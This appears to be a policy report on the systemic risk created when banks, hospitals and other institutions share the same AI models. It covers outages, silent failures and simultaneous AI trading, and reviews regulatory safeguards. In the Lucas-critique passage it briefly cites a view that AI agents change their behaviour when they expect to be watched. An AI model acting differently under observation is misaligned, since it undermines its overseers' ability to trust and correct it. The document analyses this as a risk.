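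Medical users have to validate the whole system, including the model. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that changing a prompt or a threshold can alter clinically relevant behaviour even if the base model stays the same. US regulation partly eases this burden. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that the Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future changes along with a device, and changes that follow the plan need no new application. A manufacturer that hadn't planned for a switch to a rival's model would presumably have to apply again.

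A few users who are slow to switch can account for nearly all the harm. Suppose a provider withdraws a model for 19 days. Of its 100 users, 90 switch to another model after an hour and ten can't switch at all.

| Assumption | Hours of lost service, all users |
|---|---|
| Nobody can switch | 45,600 |
| Everybody switches after an hour | 100 |
| 90 switch after an hour, ten can't | 4,650 |

A banking model with fixed links would give the first figure, which is about ten times too high. A provider that cited its typical customer would give the second, which is more than 40 times too low.

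### Repairing every copy at once

A provider can correct a model on its own servers for every customer who uses the current version, whereas no bank can make all its borrowers solvent overnight. Blier-Wong notes that insurers sharing a model can all benefit from one such fix. The nearest equivalent in finance is a central bank that lends to everybody in a panic. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025), in *When It Rains, It Pours*, estimate that the damage a cyberattack could do through US payments began to fall in the second week of March 2020, when the Federal Reserve was injecting large amounts of money.

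Some users deliberately avoid automatic repairs because an update can also change answers it wasn't meant to affect. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) advises industrial operators to stay on one model version and replay recorded faults before accepting a new one. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) calls the rate of unintended changes "leakage" and proposes that operators certify a limit on it before they replace a model. Low leakage is reassuring, but high leakage isn't necessarily bad, because the measure includes improvements as well as new mistakes.

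An analyst can add repair to a banking model as one event that restores all the affected users together. If each repair has probability q of introducing another equally serious fault, the provider will need 1/(1 − q) repairs on average. When q is 10%, that is only about 1.1 repairs, so central repair remains a large advantage unless q is very high. However, it cannot undo harm that has already happened.

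### Failures that nobody has noticed

Banks can hide bad loans for years, but a missed loan payment has a known date. An AI model can start giving bad answers without any comparable event to mark when the fault began. DebtRank counts rounds of distress, not elapsed time, so it treats a fault that lasts an hour the same as one that lasts a month.

Even an outage can become a silent failure. In 14 of 180 migrations that Kim's coders examined, the retired model had stopped responding, but the user's own software hid the error. One tool for identifying breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Another project's AI analysis failed unnoticed for weeks.

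Sharing a model could make detection faster. Suppose each hospital has a 0.1% chance per day of noticing a particular fault, and the provider repairs it as soon as one hospital reports it. A single hospital would take 1,000 days on average. If 100 hospitals share the model and notice independently, the first report comes after an average of

1/(1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) ≈ 10.5 days

The fault then lasts about 1,050 hospital-days in total, hardly more than it would at one hospital. If each of the 100 hospitals had a separate model with its own fault, the total would be 100,000 hospital-days.

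This advantage depends on hospitals checking independently and reporting what they find. If all 100 relied on the same automated auditor, with a 0.1% chance per day of detecting the fault, the total would again be 100,000 hospital-days. Danielsson describes a similar problem when financial supervisors use the same models as the banks. The supervisors miss what the banks miss, and "the agreement is read as evidence".

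### Models that change before the data arrive

Bank regulators estimate default rates from years of loans to similar borrowers, but AI models don't last that long. According to trackers cited by Kim, a typical model's life has fallen from 18–24 months to 6–12. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) reports that companies have to move their products to a new model roughly every 12 months. As with rare outages, a model could go nine months without a serious fault even if the true rate were four a year.

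Brunnermeier (2026) raises a deeper objection in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Jackson Hole conference of central bankers. The Lucas critique is that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships measured under the old policy may no longer hold. Economists usually respond by modelling people's underlying aims, which change less. Brunnermeier argues that this remedy fails for AI agents because nobody can read their aims, and their behaviour shifts with prompts, retraining and the expectation of being watched.

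The objection is serious for trading agents that respond to regulators. It matters less for outages, which often come from networks and data centres that outlast any one model, so some measurement is possible. Baker and Lee (2026), at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, built an index of the US financial system's vulnerability to cyber incidents from data on thousands of financial institutions and technology firms. An analyst could similarly estimate each provider's outage rate across several models, but would have to treat each new model's hidden faults as largely unknown.

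### Does a failure need a crisis to become systemic?

Sceptics also doubt that computer failures can cause financial crises at all. Danielsson, Fouché and Macrae (2016), in *Cyber risk as systemic risk*, distinguish the root cause of a crisis from its trigger. The root cause is excessive risk-taking, which computer failures don't produce. At most, a computer failure can trigger a crisis that was already close.

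They imagine a country's payment system failing for a few days. On an ordinary day, people would be annoyed but would expect it to come back. On 1 October 2008, people everywhere were withdrawing cash from their banks, and Britain and the eurozone were perhaps hours from running out of it. The same failure that day could have turned existing problems into a systemic crisis. In lecture slides from August 2026, Danielsson uses the term "double coincidence" for the idea that an operational failure becomes systemic only when it hits a financial system already under stress.

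Past events support the sceptics. Eisenbach and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that no cyber event had yet had truly systemic consequences for the US financial system. The outages of November 2026 disrupted several large banks but did not start a crisis. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) considers a systemic cyber event conceivable, but only if several amplifying factors coincide and the usual remedies fail.

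By a rough calculation, AI outages that occur independently of the markets would rarely begin during the acute phase of a financial crisis. Danielsson, Fouché and Macrae count one systemic crisis every 42 years in a typical rich country. If the acute phase lasts three months, the country spends one day in 168 in that phase. If an AI outage of several days happened once every five years, one would begin during an acute phase about once in 840 years.

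That figure relies on a weak assumption of independence, as the 2026 slides show. An attacker can watch market prices and wait for signs of stress, or create stress with a false report that a bank is failing. Silent failures are not random either. A model learns mostly from normal times, so silent failures are most likely in the rare conditions of a crisis, when its answers matter most.

For people to stay calm during a disruption on an ordinary day, they must also believe it is temporary. A 2020 ESRB report describes a worse case, in which people believe that account balances have been altered or destroyed beyond recovery. That belief alone could start bank runs. An AI agent that had been miswriting records unnoticed might have that effect.

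The sceptics are probably right about accidental outages at banks. Their argument doesn't extend to hospitals, where a failure can kill patients even when markets are calm. But the harm at a hospital also depends on what else is happening at the time, because losing a triage tool during a winter flu epidemic is much more dangerous than losing it in a quiet week in June.

### When AI creates the stress

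In the 2016 argument, technology can fail, but people decide what risks to take. AI now makes some of those decisions. Danielsson lists a monoculture of models among the main threats to stability, because institutions that see the same risk at the same time will all try to sell and find no buyers.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, model the choice that investors face after a shock, which is to run or to stay. A crisis happens if the share who run exceeds the system's resilience. Staying costs c and pays b if there is no crisis. AI investors always get out when they try, but human investors are slower and succeed only with probability s. If a fraction μ of investors are AI, a crisis happens whenever resilience is below

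(c/b) × [(1 − μ)s + μ]

If c/b is 0.4 and s is 0.5, this threshold is 0.2 when all the investors are human and 0.3 when half are AI. A market that can survive losing a quarter of its investors is therefore safe in the first case but not in the second.

Better information, by contrast, leaves the threshold where it is but makes investors act together on either side of it, so fewer run needlessly from a sound market and nearly all run from a weak one. Shared information can make the outcome depend on what investors expect of each other. In fund experiments by Anand and colleagues, identical models with identical information made different choices about whether to run, which fits this part of the theory.

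Danielsson and Uthemann expect crises to unfold in minutes or hours instead of the days or weeks they once took. They don't estimate how likely this is, and their model assumes that AI is faster. Danielsson expects AI to steady the market in milder shocks, because buying what others are selling will be profitable.

Brunnermeier gives a reason why a single coincidence might be enough. Algorithms already supply most of the offers to buy and sell in some markets. Switching them off abruptly would leave trades half-hedged and trigger demands for collateral. Human traders couldn't fill the gap, and they hesitate to buy in a falling market when they can't tell why an AI is selling. If a market relied on one model in this way, withdrawing the model would create the stress that, in Danielsson's argument, must already exist.

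Dependence makes this worse over time, as in Meng and Chen's model. Brunnermeier compares the weakening fallback with cash. Cash worked when cards didn't during the Iberian blackout of April 2025, but it needs cash machines and transport that nobody can rebuild in a day. He presents all this as an extreme scenario to prepare for, and thinks the benefits of AI probably outweigh such risks.

### What carries over

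Common exposure is the part of the bank comparison that applies best to AI, because its mathematics requires neither debts nor capital. The lower bound on losses from a shared model is the same whether the analyst counts dollars or missed diagnoses. Ross and colleagues likewise consider their study of shared language models closest to common exposure. An estimate for AI should therefore start with the common shock and add contagion only where there is evidence of a link.

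Thresholds can take the same form as in bank models, but they need different values. A bank's equity is on its balance sheet, while providers and hospitals would have to measure how much extra demand or work they can take.

The comparison with banks holds almost unchanged for costs that fall on others. Suppose a backup would cost a claims processor $100,000 a year and save it an expected $60,000, while saving the hospitals it serves another $80,000. The total savings exceed the cost, but the processor would lose $40,000 by buying the backup. Nagaraj and Lee show that organisations linked by contagion will spend too little on prevention, and that the shortfall grows with the harm each can pass on. Without regulation, banks hold too little capital for the same reason.

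## Which safeguards from financial regulation could work?

If a claims processor decides not to buy a backup and then fails, hospitals bear part of the cost. An organisation that chooses the most popular AI model also imposes a cost on the model's other users, because it adds to the number that will fail together. Economists call these costs externalities because they fall on people outside the decision. Externalities are a main reason governments regulate banks, and they can justify intervention even if every organisation chooses sensibly for itself.

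Suppose 100 hospitals choose between models A and B. A is better, which is worth an extra €15,000 a year to each hospital. Each model fails once every ten years on average, independently of the other. When a model fails, each hospital using it loses €1,000 for every hospital affected, including itself, because affected hospitals cannot help one another. If n hospitals use a model, each therefore expects to lose 0.1 × €1,000 × n, or €100 × n, a year.

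If every hospital uses A, each expects to lose €10,000 a year. A hospital that moved to B alone would cut its own loss to €100, but it would give up €15,000 to save €9,900, so it stays with A. The move would also have saved the other 99 hospitals €100 each, or another €9,900, leaving the 100 hospitals together €4,800 a year better off.

With n hospitals on A and the rest on B, the yearly benefit to all of them is

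€15,000 × n − €100 × (n² + (100 − n)²)

| Hospitals using A | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|
| 100 | €500,000 |
| 87 or 88 | €531,200 |
| 50 | €250,000 |

The best split keeps most hospitals on the better model, and an even split is worse than no intervention. If A were worth €20,000 more than B, it would be best for all 100 hospitals to use A. Sharing a model can also help its other users, because more hospitals could notice a silent fault. This would justify more sharing than the table indicates.

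### Naming critical third parties

Regulators can supervise the suppliers directly, as the UK does. In 2021, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded that reliance on a few cloud and other providers could threaten financial stability unless regulators oversaw them more directly (HM Treasury, 2024). A 2023 law let the Treasury name critical third parties. The first four, all cloud companies, came under supervision on 13 July 2026 (FCA, 2026, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*). The second group follows from 17 November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

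The EU's supervisors published their list of critical technology suppliers under DORA a year earlier. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that they started from the registers of contracts that financial firms file. They then judged each supplier by how much damage its failure would do, how important the firms relying on it were, how far those firms used it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace.

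| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers named | 19, in November 2025 | 9, in July and November 2026 |
| Cloud companies | Include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle |
| Others | Include data-centre, telecoms and financial technology companies | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge, Form3 |
| Specialist AI developers | None | None |

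Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on either list, although several of the listed cloud companies make their own AI models and host other companies' models. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* reports that the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee asked in January 2026 for the major AI and cloud providers to be on the British list by the end of the year. Of these, the Treasury had listed only cloud providers by early December. The law doesn't limit the length of the list, but the government expects it to stay short.

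The case for adding an AI developer is getting stronger. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) takes its figure from the latest survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. High-materiality systems are those that matter most to the firm. In the same article, the trade association techUK argues that sovereignty depends on control and choice. By that standard, a bank with a foreign supplier it can easily replace may be safer than one locked into a domestic supplier.

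British regulators can require a named supplier to test how it would cope with severe scenarios, assess itself, and report incidents to them and to the affected firms, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. They can also order a review by an outside expert. Incident reports would be especially useful for AI, because a hospital or bank told about a fault could stop relying on the model before discovering the problem itself. But the rules would have to count wrong answers as incidents, as well as interruptions.

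The EU's overseers can inspect a supplier and make recommendations. They can fine it for withholding information, but not for ignoring their recommendations. As a last resort, national supervisors can tell financial firms to stop using the supplier. If hundreds of firms depended on it, that order could cause the disruption the supervisors wanted to avoid.

It is too early to know whether naming suppliers for supervision reduces failures. Microsoft had been under British supervision for four months when its email service failed in November 2026. This failure is weak evidence about whether supervision works, because the company had begun installing the faulty fix in the summer, and British oversight covers only specific services that matter to the whole financial system. Because of this limit, naming a cloud company doesn't necessarily bring the AI models it sells under supervision.

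Supervision also costs money. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports a consultation on who should pay, open until 19 January 2027. Suppliers would probably pass on at least some of any fee to their customers. Suppliers that work in several countries may also have to answer similar questions several times. Bloomberg's European director told Wraight that "a coherent global approach will be key". RegTech Analyst's *UK and EU regulators align on critical third-party oversight* describes a signed agreement between British and EU supervisors to share information, which should reduce the duplication.

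The US government ordered the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026, so no list in Europe could have prevented it. ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), published in July, warns that suppliers subject to other countries' laws may have to restrict access for European customers. It says that there is no fully effective way to reduce the new cyber risks, and that institutions can't manage shared weaknesses on their own. It calls for coordination between AI providers, software companies, volunteers who maintain free software, financial firms and authorities, but makes no numbered recommendations.

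### "Systemic risk" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a category called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which is based mainly on what a model can do rather than on how many organisations depend on it. The law presumes that a model belongs in the category if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a rough sign of unusual ability. The European Commission can also add models, and may consider how many businesses use them when it does.

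The Act defines systemic risk as large-scale harm that the most capable models could do, for instance to public health or security. A very capable model could therefore qualify with hardly any users, while a much weaker model used by every European clearing house might not, even though its failure could stop trading across the continent.

Providers of models in this category must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. These duties might help prevent a silent failure, but they don't require providers to keep the model available, give notice before withdrawing it or help customers switch. Being in the category is therefore no substitute for supervision as a critical third party.

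### Stress tests in which the model fails

In a stress test for an availability failure, a supervisor would tell every bank that provider X had stopped responding at 9am and ask what each would do next. The most useful step is adding up the answers. Suppose 40 banks each plan to send 100 requests a second to provider Y, which can handle 1,500 more a second. Each plan would work if only one bank used it, so a supervisor who checked the plans separately could pass all 40, but together the banks would send 4,000 requests a second.

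No supervisor appears to have published a stress test for the failure of an AI model. The closest precedent is probably the European Central Bank's 2024 exercise for 109 banks, in which a hypothetical cyberattack damaged the databases of their main systems. All the banks answered questions about how they would respond, and 28 also had to carry out a real recovery. Restoring a system may reveal problems that a bank would miss when describing its plan.

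Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank of England will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 operational resilience test. The Bank is also preparing an exercise on how authorities would handle several cyber incidents at once. These plans mostly concern attacks, but a bank can also lose access to a model because of a routing error or a government order. Another exercise, covering the whole financial system, might include AI turmoil, but officials had not chosen its subject as of October, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

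The Treasury Committee wanted tests designed specifically for AI and accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed and said it was already running scenarios and simulations (Insurance Journal, 2026). Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, wrote in a letter quoted in PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability* that the Bank was adding AI to its cyber and operational tests. The Bank was doing more than the committee had acknowledged, but it had not published a test of what would happen if many banks lost access to the same model.

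A silent failure needs a different kind of test. A bank could plant errors in its model's output, in a system that can't affect customers, and measure how long its checks take to find them. Airport security managers sometimes do something similar, inserting a picture of a fake weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag to see whether the screener notices.

Suppose a model gives 2,000 answers a day, of which 2% are normally wrong, and a fault raises that to 6%. Staff who check 20 answers a day would expect to find about three errors in a week from the healthy model and eight from the faulty one, so the difference takes roughly a week to stand out from chance. By then the fault has produced 2,000 × 0.04 × 7 = 560 extra wrong answers. Checking 200 answers a day would give staff the same evidence in less than a day, after about 56 extra wrong answers, but they would have ten times as much checking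 to do.

### Simulated traders and market-wide brakes

Central banks are also using simulations to study whether AI traders would all sell at once. In *Project Logos* (2026), a joint experiment by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, language models manage simulated investment portfolios, and researchers compare their decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to know how the models interpret information and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. According to a separate BIS description of the project, they also plan to study the effects of stress and test ways of changing the models' behaviour. The project was still under way in June 2026 and had published no results.

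In the speech *Agents of change*, the deputy governor said that the simulations could be used to explore whether agents' aims might include public policy goals, and whether markets need brakes that would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a meltdown (Breeden, 2026). Stock exchanges already have circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large fall. The International Monetary Fund recommended in October 2024 that authorities review these for markets with more AI trading and require firms to map the data, models and technology they share.

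A trading halt can interrupt a chain reaction between algorithms and give people time to find a false report or a faulty instruction. But it doesn't repair the model, and the selling may resume when the market reopens. Brunnermeier warns that a halt can also leave investors with half-finished trades.

For now, Breeden said, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though that could change quickly. By November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee was warning that autonomous AI could increase market swings and drain cash from the financial system, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

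### Limits and surcharges

A concentration limit would stop too many organisations from using the same model. DORA already makes financial firms assess whether they rely too heavily on one supplier, but it sets no maximum, and no regulator seems to have set one for AI models.

Critics usually object that a limit would force some users onto worse models. In the example of 100 hospitals, a limit of 50 users per model would halve the total benefit compared with no limit. A limit of 88 would help, but to choose it a regulator would first have to learn how much better model A was, and that advantage might change with the next release.

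A surcharge could avoid part of this problem by rising with a model's popularity. If n hospitals use A, each user of A adds about €100 × n to the others' expected losses, while a user of B adds about €100 × (100 − n). Suppose the regulator charges users of A the difference:

€100 × (2n − 100)

When 87 or 88 hospitals use A, the charge is about €7,500, and the remaining users of A no longer gain by leaving at about that point. The regulator can reach the best split without knowing how much better A is, because more hospitals would pay to keep A if they valued it more highly. The regulator does need to know how much harm a joint failure would cause, which nobody has measured well, and an overestimate would drive too many hospitals away from the better model.

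A surcharge would also have to be based on a good measure of a provider's importance, as simulations by Poledna and colleagues showed for banks. A surcharge based on revenue could undercharge a provider whose only customer is a clearing house.

Limiting each organisation's reliance on any one model wouldn't necessarily make the organisations more diverse as a group. Suppose every bank splits its work equally between models A and B, but needs at least 60% of it done to stay open. If either model fails, every bank closes. If half the banks used only A and half used only B, one failure would close half of them. Splitting each bank's work is better if banks can stay open with half of it done, so a regulator would need to know the banks' thresholds before setting the limit.

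Limits and surcharges would also have to apply per base model rather than per brand, because hospitals that switched from model A to a fine-tuned version of it could still have A's silent faults.

### Fallbacks that work on the day

British financial firms must already set a limit on tolerable disruption to each important service, often as a length of time, and show that they can stay within it. If an AI model failed, that might mean restoring fraud checks within four hours by using another model, older software or staff. The requirement works well for outages but less well for silent failures, because nobody knows when the four hours began.

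A second model adds much less protection if it can fail for the same reasons as the first, as the earlier common-cause calculation showed. A buyer should therefore ask which base model and cloud each product uses, and test both models on its own cases. Form3, one of the companies on the British list, runs its payment services on several clouds at once. This protects it if one cloud fails, but a bank that bought Fable 5 through several clouds still lost access to the model in June.

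Regulators could require organisations to switch to the fallback for a day occasionally. Suppose a hospital runs four tests a year, each costing €2,000 in extra work, for a total of €8,000. If a long outage happens once every ten years and a working fallback would save the hospital €200,000 each time, the fallback would save an average of €20,000 a year. Testing would then pay for itself if it raised the chance that the fallback works by at least 40 percentage points. A smaller improvement would justify testing if regulators also counted the harm to other organisations. Regular tests also maintain staff skills, which Meng and Chen's model suggests are the hardest part of a fallback to rebuild.

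Breeden raises options that go further for essential banking systems, as questions for regulators rather than firm proposals. One bank might take over another's basic services during a disruption, as in Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme. Key firms might keep completely separate systems ready, and might also have to be able to rebuild a damaged system from bare machines. These measures could protect bank accounts even if the AI models stayed down, but duplicating a large bank's systems would cost far more than a subscription to a second model.

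The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, takes a less demanding approach. *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026) reports that the board's final guidance, published in October, contains 12 sound practices. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), which comments on the June draft, advised firms to keep a central inventory of their AI and manage suppliers' risks more closely. An inventory is a necessary first step because a bank must know which models it uses before it can arrange backups for them.

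But the practices are voluntary. According to Orrick (2026), the FSB didn't intend them as an international standard or write them for the risks from the most advanced models, though some would help with those risks. The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body, asked the FSB to keep them voluntary and argues that authorities shouldn't turn the practices and case studies into prescriptive rules (GFMA, 2026). Flexible guidance suits a fast-changing technology and may be enough where a firm bears the losses from its own failures. But it can't correct an externality, because a firm has little reason to pay for a backup that mainly protects others.

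### Updates, version freezes and notice

A provider can send an update to a few customers first and wait before giving it to the rest. CrowdStrike sent its faulty update to millions of machines at once in July 2024. If it had started with 1% of them, the crashes would have been obvious within minutes and the other 99% could have kept working.

The benefit is less obvious for silent failures. Suppose a model handles 10 million cases a day and a bad update makes it wrong in one case in 10,000. Users notice one in a hundred of these errors, and the provider then needs three days to confirm the fault and remove the update.

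| | Released to everyone | Released to 1% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers per day | 1,000 | 10 |
| Average time until the first report | 2.4 hours | 10 days |
| Wrong answers before the first report | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong answers during the repair | 3,000 | 30 |

Releasing an update to a small group first reduces the errors that occur during the repair, but not those that occur before the first report, because fewer people are there to notice them. The provider also has to run the first stage for long enough, because a one-day trial of a bad update would end without a report about 90% of the time, and everyone would then receive the update. A regulator that required staged updates would therefore need to set a minimum length or a minimum number of checked cases for the first stage.

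Delaying an update is dangerous if it closes a security hole. The ESRB warns that attackers can use a published fix to work out the flaw it repairs, and that AI has cut the time before attacks become widespread from weeks to hours. Firms have to choose between installing the fix quickly, which may break something, and testing it while they remain exposed. Providers could shorten the first stage for urgent security fixes and let customers undo them quickly. Customers could freeze other changes while a security fix goes out, so that they know what caused any new fault.

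A version freeze prevents unexpected changes in a model's answers, but it also preserves the model's existing faults. The freeze therefore needs an end date, with enough notice for customers to test the replacement. Kim's data on retired models suggest that a year's notice leads to far fewer late changes than a few months' notice.

A contract can't guarantee notice if a government orders the withdrawal, but the government could allow a transition period. The US Treasury often does this when it imposes sanctions, giving companies a few weeks to wind up existing deals. Hospitals and payment firms might keep access to an AI model long enough to switch to another, while new customers were refused access immediately. That would be too risky if the model had just become able to help an attacker, but reasonable if the order had a less urgent cause.

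### When a provider goes out of business

Regulators require large banks to plan for their own failure. In a bank resolution, the authorities keep essential services running while owners and some lenders take the losses. Deposit insurance gives customers access to their money, and debt that regulators can turn into equity lets the largest banks keep operating. Breeden compares these protections with what customers might need after a cyberattack.

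An AI provider could fail financially while its computers still worked. An administrator could then run the model for essential customers while they moved to another provider, but would need staff, computing capacity and cash to pay for both. If it cost €5 million a month to serve those customers and they needed six months to leave, the provider would have to keep €30 million where its other creditors couldn't take it. The sum might be much larger if the provider's cloud contract required it to pay for capacity that only its other customers had used.

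Converting debt into equity could rescue a provider that owed too much. It wouldn't help if a fire destroyed the data centres or a government order took the model away. A trusted custodian could hold a copy of the weights for such cases, but the copy would tempt thieves, and running it would require suitable hardware and skilled staff. The ESRB notes that governments increasingly treat the most capable models as a national-security matter, so an export order might also prevent the custodian from using the copy abroad.

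Britain's energy market offers another precedent. After more than 20 small energy suppliers failed in 2021, the regulator moved most of their customers to other suppliers. Their power stayed on because every supplier's electricity arrives through the same wires. AI models aren't interchangeable in this way, so a regulator would have to arrange a hospital's replacement model, and have the hospital test it, before the original failed.

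The British rules for critical third parties already cover how a supplier manages changes to its systems and ends a service in an orderly way. If the Treasury designated an AI developer as a critical third party, these rules could provide the basis for staged updates and continuity plans. They would protect only the financial sector's use of the model, unless the developer chose to treat other customers the same way.

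### Insurance, liability and spare capacity

Insurance works poorly when all the customers suffer losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 organisations for €100,000 each, and each has a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. The expected cost is €1,000 per customer, whether or not the losses coincide. The insurer must also hold enough money to pay its claims in all but one year in a thousand, and each euro it holds beyond the premiums costs it eight cents a year.

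If failures among an insurer's 1,000 customers are independent, there are rarely more than 21 claims, and a premium of about €1,080 per customer covers the costs. If all the customers share one model, the insurer needs €100 million available and has to charge each of them about €8,300. Many would refuse to pay that, even though the payout would help them after an outage. Governments support terrorism insurance for a similar reason and could do the same for AI failures, but cheap public cover would reduce the incentive to use different models.

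Insurers could charge premiums that rise with the number of customers using the same model, which would work much like a surcharge. They could also offer a discount to customers with a tested fallback. To do either well, they would first have to find out which base model each customer uses.

In December 2025, advisers to the ESRB, including Cecchetti and Lumsdaine, proposed giving AI providers and users more "skin in the game" by making them bear more of the losses they cause. They also proposed adjusting banks' capital and liquidity requirements for AI. Liability would give providers a direct reason to prevent silent failures, but it works only if somebody can trace the harm to the model. Even under a strict law, a provider with too little money can't pay for a disaster.

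A bank can cover losses with money, but a hospital in an AI outage needs a working model or more staff. Spare computing capacity is therefore a closer equivalent to bank capital than cash reserves are. Suppose three equal providers each run at 90% of capacity. If one fails and all its users move to the other two, demand on each rises to 135% of capacity. If only essential users can move, and they make up 5% of demand, it rises to just 92.25%. Regulators could require providers to give essential users priority, as telephone companies do for emergency officials. This would avoid paying to keep a third of the world's AI chips idle so that every user could move. Regulators would have to decide who counts as essential before an outage, and every user would have a reason to ask to be included.

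### The United States and other sectors

The United States has no public list like those in Britain and the EU. Under a 1962 law, its bank regulators can examine companies that perform certain services for banks, and they keep lists of those companies' clients. But this isn't a general regime for AI models that many banks depend on.

In August 2026, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, warned about the risks from the most advanced models in his *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*. Breeden had pointed out in June that the effects of AI can cross borders when countries depend on the same technology. If only Britain and the EU supervise an AI provider, they can ask about its American data centres but will find it harder to enforce improvements there.

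Hospitals have no equivalent regime either. US privacy rules require them to plan how they would recover patient data and keep working in an emergency, and medical-device rules cover some AI tools. Neither set of rules requires an authority to find out how many hospitals would lose the same model at once. In the EU, the NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires many hospitals and energy companies to manage the risks from their suppliers. It also covers cloud companies directly, but not AI model providers as such. A British bill introduced in November 2025 proposed letting regulators name critical suppliers to services such as health and energy, which would come closer to financial regulation.

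North American reliability standards require electricity planners to show that the grid can keep working after it loses a single major component, such as a large power station or transmission line. A regulator could similarly require a hospital group or clearing house to keep its essential services running after it loses any one AI model. The regulator would not need to estimate how likely that loss is. If the test removed every product built on the same base model at once, it would also reveal backups that depend on that model.

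A regulator with authority only over banks could still leave them exposed to failures in other sectors. If a model failure stopped an electricity company or a claims processor, the banks' own backups wouldn't restore power or pay hospitals. Supervisors in different sectors would need to combine their lists of suppliers and agree which services get priority. The safeguards below therefore work best when they cover every sector that depends on the model.

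| Safeguard | Outages and withdrawals | Silent failures | Contagion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming critical third parties | Helps through testing and early warnings, but can't stop a foreign government's order | Helps if providers must report wrong answers | Helps supervisors find shared suppliers |
| Stress tests | Show whether fallbacks work | Help if testers plant errors | Show whether users would overload the same backup |
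| Trading halts | No help | Give people time to look for the fault | Can interrupt a chain of sales, but may leave trades unfinished |
| Concentration limits and surcharges | Fewer organisations fail together | Help only if the models make different errors | Reduce the number of users who switch at once |
| Tested fallbacks | Strong protection if they share few causes of failure | Help once somebody notices the fault | Reduce knock-on harm, but may overload another provider |
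| Staged updates and version freezes | Strong protection against bad updates | Help if the first stage lasts long enough | Stop a bad update from reaching linked organisations at once |
| Notice before withdrawal | Strong protection, except when an order allows no notice | No help | Spreads switching over time |
| Continuity plans | Strong protection if the provider goes bankrupt | No help | Prevent a sudden rush to other providers |
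| Insurance and liability | Pay for financial losses afterwards | Reward prevention if victims can trace the cause | Help affected firms pay what they owe |
| Priority access to spare capacity | Keeps essential users working | No help unless the fault forces users to switch | Prevents overload at other providers |
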